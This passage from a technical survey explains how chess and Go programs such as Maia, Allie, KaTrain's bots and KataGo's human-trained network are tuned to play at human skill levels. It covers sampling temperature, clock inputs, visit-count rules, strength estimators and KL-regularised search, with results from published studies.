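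In the 2020 study, adding even a short tree search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a search that penalises moves for straying from Maia's own probabilities. This version predicted human moves slightly better than Maia alone, with a larger improvement for players rated above the model's training level. People do look ahead, so a little search helps as long as it favours moves they would consider.

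The project's website, Maia Chess, offers opponents for any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. Going lower may be difficult, at least for models that start from a strong engine. Siu and Istead froze a full-strength Leela network and trained additional layers to adjust its moves in response to written requests, including requests for a particular rating. When they asked for ratings far below those in the training games, the play partly drifted back towards stronger moves. They thought the frozen network was probably the cause.

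### Why the most likely human move is too strong

A model can predict the players in its training games very well and still beat them. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues acknowledged that each Maia plays above the level of the games it learned from. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

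A model that always plays the most likely human move can play better than the players it imitates. For example, if 40% of players at some level find the good move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six errors, each error is played by only 10%. Such a model, if it has learned these percentages perfectly, will play the good move every time. If each error loses two pawns, the players lose an average of 1.2 pawns in this position and the model loses nothing.

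The model could instead sample, which means drawing a move at random according to the probabilities. It would then find the good move 40% of the time and lose 1.2 pawns on average, just like the players. A setting called temperature covers the ground in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, the chance of the good move changes as follows:

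| Temperature | Chance of the good move | Average loss (pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 40% | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.05 |
| Close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Sometimes many players make the same error. If 30% of players find the good move but 45% fall for the same tempting capture, the model makes that capture every time and does worse than the players. Since the Maia models play above their training level overall, players at those levels presumably make different serious errors more often than they make the same one. The same effect may explain why most of the Maia models best predicted players slightly stronger than those they had learned from.

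### Models that outplay their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can become stronger than every player it imitates. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data, and a score R measures how good a player's moves are on average. A model that learns the data perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities that the k players give it. If the model samples from these probabilities, its score is the average of the players' scores:

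R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

A model that samples its moves plays at the average level of the players it imitates, so it can at best equal the strongest of them. A low temperature removes this limit because the model then plays the move with the most support, as if the players had voted, and that move can be better than any one player's usual choice.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw the games as text, without a board or any ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three Lichess levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating, and with plain sampling no model exceeded the highest rating allowed in its training data.

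Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five points in some. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake at a critical moment, and a vote removes many such mistakes.

The researchers suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because its training data were less varied. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise. They found less variety in the moves of each higher-rated group, but could measure it only in positions that had occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame. Three models are also too few to show whether this explanation is right.

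In a follow-up experiment, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each knew only some of them and made errors independently. They trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly at temperature 0. With plain sampling, it stayed close to the experts' own level. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and voting does not correct a shared misconception such as the tempting capture.

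The rule for choosing moves can also change the ratings of other chess networks by hundreds of points. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports a tournament between ten configurations of a network that plays without search and was not built to imitate people. When the configurations sampled their moves, their ratings spanned about 670 Elo points, and those that concentrated their probability on fewer moves did better. In a comparison that used only each configuration's top move, the ratings spanned about 30 points. A rating for such a network therefore means little unless the reader knows how the network picks its moves.

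A human-imitating model has some hidden strength. The same weights that play like 1000-rated humans under plain sampling can play at about 1500 when someone lowers the temperature. But this strength comes from removing errors that the players did not share, so the model has far less of it than a weakened Stockfish does.

### Playing too well in time trouble

People play worse when they are running out of time, but the Maia models' training data includes little of this play. The developers removed moves made with under 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are harder to predict. Maia-3 also doesn't receive the clock as an input.

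Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured the effect of time information using two models built like Maia-3. Both had about 23 million parameters and trained on the same games, including the hurried moves. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, while the other received zeros instead. They tested the models on 1.5 million positions from games played in May 2026.

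The model with the clock was only slightly more accurate overall than the model without it, at 56.19% versus 55.46%. The gap grew to about 2.5 percentage points when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. The clock had a larger effect on quality of play. Human players lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. When time was that short, the model with the clock lost 1.4 centipawns per move more than the humans, which is within the margin of error. The model without the clock lost 14.9 fewer than the humans, so it played too well to match them.

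The researchers then gave the model false clock readings. They used positions in which the players really had been short of time:

| Player | Blunder rate when nearly out of time |
|---|---|
| Humans | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |
| Model with a false reading of plenty of time | 9.0% |

The board was the same in every case, so the change in the clock readings caused the drop from 11.4% to 9.0%. Both models sampled their moves at temperature 1, so the excess strength did not come from always playing the most likely move. A model without clock readings has to learn a compromise between calm and hurried play, and this one was slightly too weak when players had time and too strong when they did not. The comparison of move quality used only one training run per model, but Dziwniel and Lu repeated the accuracy comparison with three pairs of shorter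 runs and found the same pattern.

They also trained a 79-million-parameter version and compared it with the released Maia-3. Their model was 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall and 4.92 points more accurate when players were nearly out of time. Replacing its clock readings with ones from unrelated positions removed 4.3 points of that 4.92-point advantage. On the kind of positions that Maia-3's developers tested on, it was only 0.42 points more accurate. Maia-3's 57.1% accuracy therefore applies to unhurried blitz play, and Maia-3 would probably play too steadily in the last seconds of a game.

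### What top-move accuracy leaves out

No model could reach 100% on the move-matching test, because people of the same rating choose different moves, and even the same person may choose differently on another day. A model also scores higher if it always plays the most likely move than if it varies its moves as people do. In the example with six scattered errors, a model that predicts the probability of each move perfectly and always plays the most likely one matches 40% of the players. If it samples from those probabilities instead, it matches only 22% of them (0.4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 × 0.1), although its play is exactly as varied and as weak as theirs. A developer who aimed only for high accuracy would therefore choose the first version, which plays better than the people it is meant to imitate.

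Siu and Istead also report expected accuracy, the average probability a model gives to the move the human played. This is the share of moves the model would match if it sampled from its probabilities. On their blitz benchmark, Maia scored 50% by its top move and 38% by expected accuracy, Maia-2 scored 52% and 41%, and Allie scored 56% and 44%. These three models rank in the same order on both measures, but two versions of Siu and Istead's own model do not. The version that also trained on information about time and results did slightly worse by its top move (54.7% against 55.5%) and better by expected accuracy (43.8% against 42.2%).

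Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) took the objection further in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. They adapted Maia-2 to imitate sixteen leading players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov, and then added a tree search. The search lowered average move-matching accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%. To compare styles, they plotted each move as a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid, and measured how differently the model's and the player's moves were distributed across the cells, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Search reduced this difference from 0.141 to 0.101, but two sets of games by the same player differed by only 0.046 on average.

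Such a coarse grid can put very different moves in the same square, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search may only have smoothed out the distribution without bringing the style any closer. They also had Maia-2 play only its most likely move in the comparison. Sampling from its probabilities would have been a simpler way to restore human variety, and without that test it is hard to conclude that the search captured a player's style. Dziwniel and Lu check more directly whether a model is as weak as the people it copies, by sampling its moves and comparing blunder rates.

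## Go programs set to a human rank

Go players measure skill in ranks. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down towards 1 kyu as they improve (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Strong amateurs then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan, or to 9 dan on some servers, and professionals have their own dan ranks. One amateur rank is traditionally worth one handicap stone, an extra stone for the weaker player at the start of the game. *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) puts the distance from 30 kyu to the top professional rank at about 3,000 Elo points.

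Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Many games are decided by life and death, meaning whether a surrounded group can still escape capture. A program that uses search can judge this far more reliably than most amateurs. If it gives up a few points at a time, it is still a frustrating opponent because it keeps winning the fights, and one dead group can be worth thirty points.

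A modern Go program stays above an ordinary player's level even without search. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly from self-play, is far stronger than any human. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a version without search still played roughly as well as a top-100 European player. Reducing the search causes a different problem in programs that depend on it. Wu and colleagues warn that such a program may misread a ladder, a zigzag chase that beginners learn early, and that its strength collapses once the number of simulations falls below a certain point.

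### KaTrain's hand-made bots

KaTrain is a free teaching program built on KataGo. Its developer, who posts as sanderl, described several weakened bots in *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain* (2020), after they had played about 6,000 games on the Online Go Server (OGS) in three weeks. One of them, ScoreLoss, uses KataGo's estimate of how many points each move gives away:

chance of a move ∝ e^(−strength × points lost)

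At a strength of 0.5, a move that loses one point is 61% as likely as the best move, one that loses four points is 14% as likely, and one that loses twenty is about 1/22,000 as likely. The bot therefore often gives away single points but almost never loses a large group. This fits Sanderl's description of ScoreLoss, which was extremely good at life and death and didn't miss urgent moves, but was weak in the endgame, where losing a single point is a serious mistake.

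Making larger errors more likely would not have made the bot more human. Sanderl pointed out that misjudging a group in the corner might lose as many points as ignoring an atari (a threat to capture on the next move) against twenty stones. People often make the first mistake but hardly ever make the second.

Other KaTrain bots use only KataGo's policy, without search. Always playing the policy's top move gives a strength of about 4 dan on OGS, so sanderl looked for ways to make the bots weaker. The Policy-Pick bot draws a random sample of the legal moves and plays the one the policy rates highest. In sanderl's example game, the sample was five moves plus a third of the legal ones. With 200 legal moves, the sample is 71 moves, and it leaves out the policy's top move nearly two times in three. If the policy gives the top move a probability of at least 95%, the bot plays it even when it isn't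 in the sample.

The override often misses urgent moves, because the policy measures how much probability the network gives a move relative to the others, not how urgent the move is. If two moves would each save a group, the policy gives each about 50%, and the override does not apply. In the 200-move example, both moves are missing from the sample about 40% of the time, and the group dies. A routine opening move can get over 80% even when several others are just as reasonable. KaTrain's project page, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, rates variants of this bot at about 5 kyu if they favour moves near the last one or far from it, and at about 7 kyu if they favour the centre or the edges.

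Sanderl's favourite bot, Policy-Weighted, samples its moves from the policy after raising each probability to a fixed power, much like the temperature setting in chess models. It ignores moves below a minimum probability, which was 0.1% in the posted game. A player ranked 4 to 5 kyu lost one quick game against it and won another by 18.5 points. The second game felt natural for about 150 moves, but then the bot fell behind, began to play strange moves and overlooked immediate threats.

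The Balance bot aims to win by about two points. When it is further ahead, it looks for moves that lose a limited number of points. The same player still lost to it by more than 35 points every time. Sanderl, who was around 7 kyu, had the same experience and explained that the bot couldn't find bad enough moves quickly enough. A later bot called KataJigo aims to win by half a point, typically by answering a mistake with one of its own.

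### Choosing moves by visit count

Wu and colleagues left the search at full strength and changed only the final choice of move. A Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best, so the number of visits to a move, N, is a rough measure of its quality. The program then picks move a with probability

p(a) = N(a)^z / Σ N(b)^z

where the sum runs over all candidate moves and z sets the strength. Sephton and colleagues had introduced this rule in 2015 for a game called Lords of War, where it covered a range of only about 100 Elo points. Wu and colleagues added a threshold that removes every move with less than a tenth of the top move's visits. Suppose four moves receive 500, 200, 60 and 40 visits. The last one falls below the threshold of 50, and the others have these chances:

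| z | 500 visits | 200 visits | 60 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 1 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| −1 | 8% | 21% | 70% |

They tested the rule on ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals. Each version had one second per move and played 250 games against the version with z = 0.

| Setting | Win rate against z = 0 | Elo relative to full strength |
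|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 97.6% | 0 |
| z = 2 | 94.4% | −153 |
| z = 1 | 91.2% | −237 |
| z = 0 | 50% | −644 |
| z = −1 | 21.6% | −868 |
| z = −2 | 12.4% | −983 |
| Always the least-visited candidate | 7.2% | −1088 |

The rating fell by 830 points as z went from 2 to −2. A straight line fitted the results with an error of about 48 points, so a developer can calculate the z needed for a desired drop in Elo. The same rule worked in *2048*, a single-player puzzle with random events, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022).

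The threshold makes the scale predictable. Without it, the program may choose moves that the search visited only once or twice to explore them, and its strength drops abruptly. With a much stricter threshold, fewer than two candidates remain on average, and z has little effect.

But the threshold also limits how weak the program can get. Even at its weakest setting, ELF chooses only moves that its search examined enough to pass the threshold. Wu and colleagues estimated that with ELF, their method covers ratings from about 3300 to 4300. To reach beginners, they had to apply it to three weaker versions of another program, CGI, the weakest of which covered roughly 900 to 2000.

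The rule doesn't make a program bad at life and death either. When only one move saves a group, a good search gives that move nearly all the visits, so the alternatives fall below the threshold and the program plays the saving move at every value of z. Stockfish's Skill Level has the opposite fault because it keeps at least four candidate moves, however bad they are.

### A strength estimate inside the search

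Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, changed the search itself. They first trained a network, the strength estimator, that takes a position and a move and returns a score for how strong a player the move suggests. They used 495,000 games from the Fox server as training data, divided equally among eleven groups from 9 dan down to 3–5 kyu. They excluded weaker players, whose ranks change too quickly to be reliable labels.

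In each training step, the network scores seven random moves from every group and averages them to give β₁ for the strongest group, β₂ for the next, and so on. Training then adjusts the network to raise the following quantity for every group i:

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βᵢ₊₁ + … + e^βₙ)

This is the probability, in a standard model of contests, that group i beats all the weaker groups together. Raising it for every group pushes the averages into the right order. A single move is weak evidence about a player, since even a beginner can find a good one, but an average over many moves is much stronger evidence.

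The estimator identified the correct group more than 80% of the time after 15 games and 97.5% of the time after 100. An ordinary classifier trained on the same groups reached only 49% after 100 games. If a miss by one group counts as correct, the estimator was right almost 80% of the time from a single game. It did worst on 8 dan players, probably because Fox's top rank of 9 dan also includes professionals and programs, so many strong amateurs end up at 8 dan. When Chen and colleagues trained it on just the highest and lowest groups, it still learned to place the nine groups in between, though it needed 38 games to reach 80%.

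To play at a chosen rank, the program combines this score with the usual search. At each step it explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × (P − c₁ × δ) × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the estimated chance of winning, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the move's visit count, and c and c₁ are constants. The new term, δ, is the distance between the move's strength score and the score typical of the target rank, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A move that is too strong for the rank loses as much priority as one that is too weak by the same amount. The target also depends on the move number, because weak players copy strong players' openings and the ranks look alike for the first few moves.

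The search visits many moves that no human would play, and an estimator that has seen only human moves gives them unreliable scores. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an extra, weakest group made up of random legal moves. The two versions were almost equally good at naming ranks, but they gave very different results inside the search:

| Target rank | Win rate against the 5 dan setting, with random moves in training | Same, without random moves | Human moves matched, with random moves | Same, without random moves | Human moves matched by plain search |
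|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 dan | 73.6% | 4.4% | 53.7% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 dan | 62.4% | 1.2% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 dan | 50% | 0% | 50.4% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| 3 dan | 43.2% | 1.2% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| 1 dan | 20.8% | 0% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| 3–5 kyu | 4.0% | 0% | 48.2% | 51.4% | 46.9% |

The version without random moves lost nearly every game at every setting, yet on average it matched more human moves than any other program in the study. The matching test gives every mismatch the same small penalty, whether the move is harmless or loses the game, so a program can score well on the test and still be a very weak opponent. In chess, the same version did badly at both winning games and matching human moves.

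Chen and colleagues instead highlight the comparison with the visit-count method. Their working version matched 51.3% of human moves on average, while the visit-count method, adjusted to play at the same strengths, matched 42.6%. Part of the gap arises because the visit-count method samples its moves, which tends to lower a program's matching score. Plain search, with no adjustment for rank, matched 50.4%, so guiding the search by rank added only 0.9 percentage points. All the programs also matched strong players more often than weak ones, as depth-limited Stockfish did in chess.

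The working version produces an orderly scale of strength. In a tournament between programs, its 8 dan, 6 dan, 4 dan, 2 dan and 1–2 kyu settings rated 1706, 1586, 1527, 1424 and 1283, or about 53 points per rank. A developer in *How Deep is your Go?*, a discussion on the OGS forum, put the gap between 1 kyu and 1 dan on that server at 81 points, so the program's levels may be closer together than the human ranks they are named after. Chen and colleagues tested the settings only against other programs, so a "3 dan" setting that beats the "1 dan" setting might still lose to real 3 dan players.

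In chess, the estimator needed 26 games to exceed 80% accuracy across eight rating groups from 1000 to 2599. The adjusted search matched 47.3% of human moves, compared with 46.6% for plain search.

### KataGo's human-trained network

In the discussion *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, Limeztone suggested training a small network on ordinary players' games and using it to decide which of KataGo's mistakes looked natural. Another player said that a bad move is probably a natural error if a network trained on 9 kyu players rates it as likely. Sanderl doubted that the improvement would justify running two networks.

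KataGo's developers released such a network in July 2024 with version 1.15.0. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* describes it as trained on a large number of human games from many ranks and periods. Like the later Maia models in chess, it uses a single set of weights for every level. In one example position, it predicts that a 20 kyu player will follow the opponent's last move, a 1 dan player will consider moves that make good local shape, and a 9 dan player will attack the one weak point in the opponent's position.

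The user selects one of the profiles listed in KataGo's documentation, which cover every rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan in either the modern opening style or the style of 2016, before players began to copy AlphaZero. Other profiles imitate professionals of any year from 1800 to 2023. The user can also give the two players different ranks, since people play differently against someone stronger, but gaps of more than nine ranks have little training data, according to the documentation. *KataGo v1.15.x* reports that the network's predictions for one early corner invasion change sharply between 2017 and 2018, when professionals were learning from the new programs.

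To imitate a rank as closely as possible, the documentation recommends sampling moves in proportion to the network's probabilities, without searching beyond the current position. Even a few visits of search make the play too strong, because the search solves tactical problems that players of that rank would get wrong.

The human network normally runs beside KataGo's main network, and users can combine the two. The simplest combination is for passing, which is how a Go game ends. Some old game records leave out the passes, so the human network sometimes passes too early, particularly at weaker ranks. The documentation suggests letting the main network search at least 50 positions and decide whether to pass, while the human network chooses all other moves.

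To get stronger play that still looks human, KataGo can choose a move with probability proportional to

human probability × e^(utility / 0.5)

The main network's search supplies the utility, which measures how good the outcome is likely to be. A drop of 0.5 in utility means losing about 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. Suppose players of some rank choose a mistake twice as often as the correct move. Under plain sampling, the program finds the correct move 33% of the time. The formula raises this to 58% if the mistake lowers utility by 0.5, and to 79% if the mistake lowers it by 1.0. The formula therefore makes serious errors rare but keeps harmless human habits. Some evidence suggests that this kind of mixture can also be realistic for very strong players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that adding a search guided by a human-trained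 policy improved both playing strength in Go and predictions of professionals' moves.

Version 1.15.2, from August 2024, added a ready-made 9 dan configuration that uses search. The developers think this configuration may be slightly stronger than any human while keeping some human style. They have not replaced the human network since. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for version 1.16.5 in May, mentions no new human network, and in July 2026 KataGo's *Extra Networks* still listed only the 2024 version under human-trained networks. The full-strength networks have kept improving, and KataGo's developers announced a very strong new one in April 2026.

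### How close the human network comes to its rank

KataGo's author estimated in *How Deep is your Go?* that the network, sampled as recommended, should be within a few stones of its nominal rank from the kyu levels up to the middle or high dan ranks. Above that it is weaker than its nominal rank, because top players read out long sequences and a network can't match them without search. The author added that servers and Go associations usually differ by at least a few stones on what a rank means. The author gave no match results to support the estimate.

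Players have reported the network playing both weaker and stronger than its set rank. In *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a beginner of about 18 to 20 kyu reported routinely beating it at settings as strong as 10 kyu, but felt sure of losing to a real 10 kyu player and wondered whether the configuration was at fault. In *How Deep is your Go?*, a player set the network to 20 kyu, had it play a 15 kyu bot, and ran the moves through a student's rank-estimating program, which rated them close to dan level.

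KataGo's author looked at the game and noticed that the supposed 20 kyu player almost always chose the network's most likely move, even when that move had less than half the total probability. This suggested that the player's script wasn't sampling from the network's move probabilities. Always choosing the most likely move would remove most of the blunders, as it does in the Maia models. The rank estimator may also have been unreliable, since it was trained on human games from OGS and had given other users odd ratings for programs.

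There is better evidence that the rank setting captures real differences between players. In *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025) measured the probability the network assigned to a player's moves at ten different ranks. Combining these probabilities with Chen and colleagues' strength score and a measure of points lost raised the accuracy of rank estimates from 84% to 92% over 20 games. The network's 3 dan and 3 kyu profiles therefore predict different moves, and the difference corresponds to how players at those ranks move. Only rated games against people could show whether the 3 dan profile wins as many games as a 3 dan player.

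The training data may blur the differences between ranks. According to KataGo's documentation, the data include inaccurately recorded ranks and some games by sandbaggers and by cheats who used programs. A network that imitates players labelled 5 kyu will also have learned a little from much stronger players who were pretending to be 5 kyu.

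## Matching an opponent's strength

Tests against other programs can't show whether a level suits people of that rating, and even the rating gaps between levels can be inaccurate. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) found that Stockfish's 2400 and 2600 settings were only about 100 Elo points apart. Zhang and colleagues tested their chess model Allie against people in thousands of games on Lichess.

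### How Allie works

Allie treats a chess game much as a language model treats text, as a sequence of tokens. Each move is one of 1,968 tokens that name the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The sequence begins with tokens for the two players' ratings and the time control, followed by the moves. The network isn't given the board position separately, because the moves determine it.

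The network started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Each rating token blends a weak token and a strong one, a method later borrowed for Maia-3.

At every point in the game, three separate outputs, called heads, predict the next move, the number of seconds a person would think about it, and the result of the game (from −1 if Black wins to 1 if White wins). For each move in the training games, the network pays a penalty:

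penalty = −log(probability of the human's move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total. The predicted thinking times correlate well with the real ones (0.70, where 1 would be perfect), though they tend to be too short. The predicted results fit the outcomes about as well as Stockfish's evaluations do after a search of a million positions, partly because Allie also has the players' ratings. Allie treats resigning as a possible move, and it resigned in 86% of the test positions where the human player did and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on.

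The simplest version of Allie draws its move at random from the predicted probabilities. Two other versions add a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the move and result predictions. One of these always runs 50 simulations. The other, with adaptive search, follows the predicted thinking time:

simulations = k × predicted seconds, rounded down

Zhang and colleagues set k so that the average is also 50 simulations. If the average prediction were five seconds, k would be 10. An obvious recapture that takes a person one second would then get 10 simulations, and a hard decision that takes twenty seconds would get 200.

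### The Lichess study

Over several weeks, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against five programs. Three were the versions of Allie just described, each set to its opponent's rating. A fourth version of Allie was always set to 2500 and always played its most likely move, to show how strong the network could get without search. The fifth program was the original Maia, using whichever of its nine models was closest to the opponent's rating.

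To measure skill calibration error, Zhang and colleagues sorted opponents into groups spanning 200 rating points and calculated each program's performance rating against each group. A program that scores 50% performs at the group's average rating, and one that scores 75% performs 193 points above it. The error is the absolute difference between the performance rating and the group's average.

| Program | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
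|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, ordinary search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, closest model | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search, fixed at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |

An error of 49 points corresponds to scoring about 57% or 43% instead of 50%. Part of the error is luck, which doesn't cancel out because the measure ignores whether a program played too strongly or too weakly. If the games were split evenly among the programs and rating groups, each performance rating would be based on about 190 games, and even a perfectly matched program would have a mean error of roughly 20 points.

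Search did not help Allie match opponents at every rating. Against 1100-rated players, the version without search came closest to its target, and adaptive search made Allie nearly 100 points too strong. Against 2500-rated players, adaptive search brought Allie within about 30 points of its target, whereas ordinary search left it about 180 points short. Both searches used the same average number of simulations, so the difference came from adaptive search running more of them in positions where people would think longest.

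All the players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected both how they played and how they answered the survey afterwards. The study can't separate the effect on their play from Allie's own strength. In the survey, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Players often complained of blunders late in the game and of long pauses when only one move made sense. One player rated 2004 disliked that Allie would trade pieces when it was a piece down, but would not have suspected a program in an ordinary game. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with players who don't know whether their opponent is human.

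The results cover only blitz. In *Allie the Chess Bot*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues recommend a second version that supports every time control and that they describe as much better and faster.

### Why the versions without search fell short

Against players rated above 2400, Allie without search scored 11.1% and Maia scored 12.5%. Maia has an obvious handicap because its highest-rated model imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. Allie did not have this handicap, since its rating input went up to 3000.

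The network might have lacked the strength, or its rating setting might have failed to bring that strength out. The version fixed at 2500 helps distinguish these explanations because it always plays the most likely move, which avoids many of the scattered errors that random sampling lets through. It was much stronger than the sampling version against weak players, but still lost 75% of its games to players above 2400 and performed at only 2260 against the 2500-rated group. Since setting a high rating and choosing the likeliest moves was not enough, the shortfall looks like a limit of ability. A weakened Stockfish, by contrast, has far more strength than its setting lets it use.

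The missing skill is probably calculation. Game records contain the move a strong player chose, but not the lines the player examined and rejected, so a network without search has to guess the result of that work in one step. One opponent rated 2038 noticed the effect when Allie gave away a piece and no tactic could explain the mistake.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* describes the same pattern in Maia's public Lichess ratings. The weakest models are stronger than the players they imitate, but from one level to the next, the models improve less than the players do. Maia 1900, at the top of the range, is clearly weaker than the players it learned from, except in bullet games, where people have almost no time to calculate.

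Networks can play better without search if they are trained on stronger play. Monroe and colleagues note that those trained to copy a strong engine reach grandmaster level. Training a larger network on the same human games would probably help little, since doubling Allie's size raised its move-matching accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Accuracy at predicting human moves is a poor guide to whether an engine can match an opponent's strength. Adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9% but added almost 400 Elo points to its performance against 2500-rated players. Maia-3 is more accurate than Allie with or without adaptive search, but that doesn't show that it could match the same players.

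### Search that stays close to human moves

An ordinary search would soon drag a human-imitating model towards engine moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore studied searches that pay a penalty for departing from human play. The program tries to choose the move probabilities π that maximise

expected result − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is the policy of a model trained on human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all moves a, and it is zero when the two sets are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If the expected result of each move, Q(a), is fixed, the best choice is

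π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

KataGo's formula for stronger but still human-looking play has the same form, with λ equal to 0.5.

Suppose people choose a tempting mistake 60% of the time and a good move almost all the rest. A third move is slightly better still, but looks so strange that only one person in 10,000 plays it. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the expected results are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The formula gives these probabilities:

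| λ | Tempting mistake | Good move | Strange best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 60% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 83% | 0.06% |
| 0.02 | almost never | 96% | 4% |
| 0.01 | almost never | 15% | 85% |

With a moderate penalty, the program mostly plays good moves that many people also find. It starts to play like an engine only when the penalty is very small.

In chess and Go, an ordinary tree search already behaves roughly like this if the human policy guides it. A constant, c, controls how strongly the policy steers the search, so raising c has the same effect as raising λ. The developers of Maia had found that search made its predictions worse, but they had used the settings of a standard engine. Jacob and colleagues tried a range of values with 50 simulations per move and measured move-matching accuracy:

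| Model and players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go model, professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The best value of c was lower for stronger chess players, and search improved predictions of their moves more, as expected if stronger players calculate more. With some settings, the model with search won over 90% of games against the same model without search and still predicted human moves better. A 90% score corresponds to a gain of about 380 Elo points. Jacob and colleagues didn't test these programs against people, so the evidence from play against people comes from Allie's games on Lichess.

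With adaptive search, a fixed c would make the penalty shrink as the number of simulations grew, so Allie would play less like a human in the positions where it searched most. Zhang and colleagues instead made c grow with the square root of the number of simulations, which keeps the penalty constant.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates the human model from the search. Matilda takes the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3 and scores each one with Stockfish. A small network then raises or lowers their probabilities. The adjustments start at zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's before training. The network learns from games how much weight to give Stockfish's scores when predicting strong players' moves, whereas Jacob and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by hand.

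For players rated below 2500, Matilda uses no engine scores and predicts moves about as well as Maia-3. Up to 2800, the scores hardly help. Above 3000, they raise move-matching accuracy in blitz from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement is largest where the move Maia-3 predicts fails tactically and the player chose the engine's top move instead. When the player chose any other move, the scores made the predictions slightly worse.

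Undetected cheating could produce the same pattern. Bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged supplied at least 76% of the raw data for ratings above 3000, and after Carlson removed them, only 105 players remained in that test group. But a version for Go also improved predictions of professional games from 2014 and 2015, before superhuman programs existed, and made almost no difference for amateurs. Some of the benefit therefore probably reflects human calculation.

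Maia-3 is also hard to control at the top of its rating scale. Its training grouped all games above 2600 together, which gave it little basis for distinguishing a player rated 2700 from one rated 3200. In one middlegame position, setting both ratings to 3200 cut the probability of its top move from 65% to 27%. Carlson's results concern predictions, so they don't show whether Matilda would score 50% against opponents of a given rating.

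### Adapting during the game

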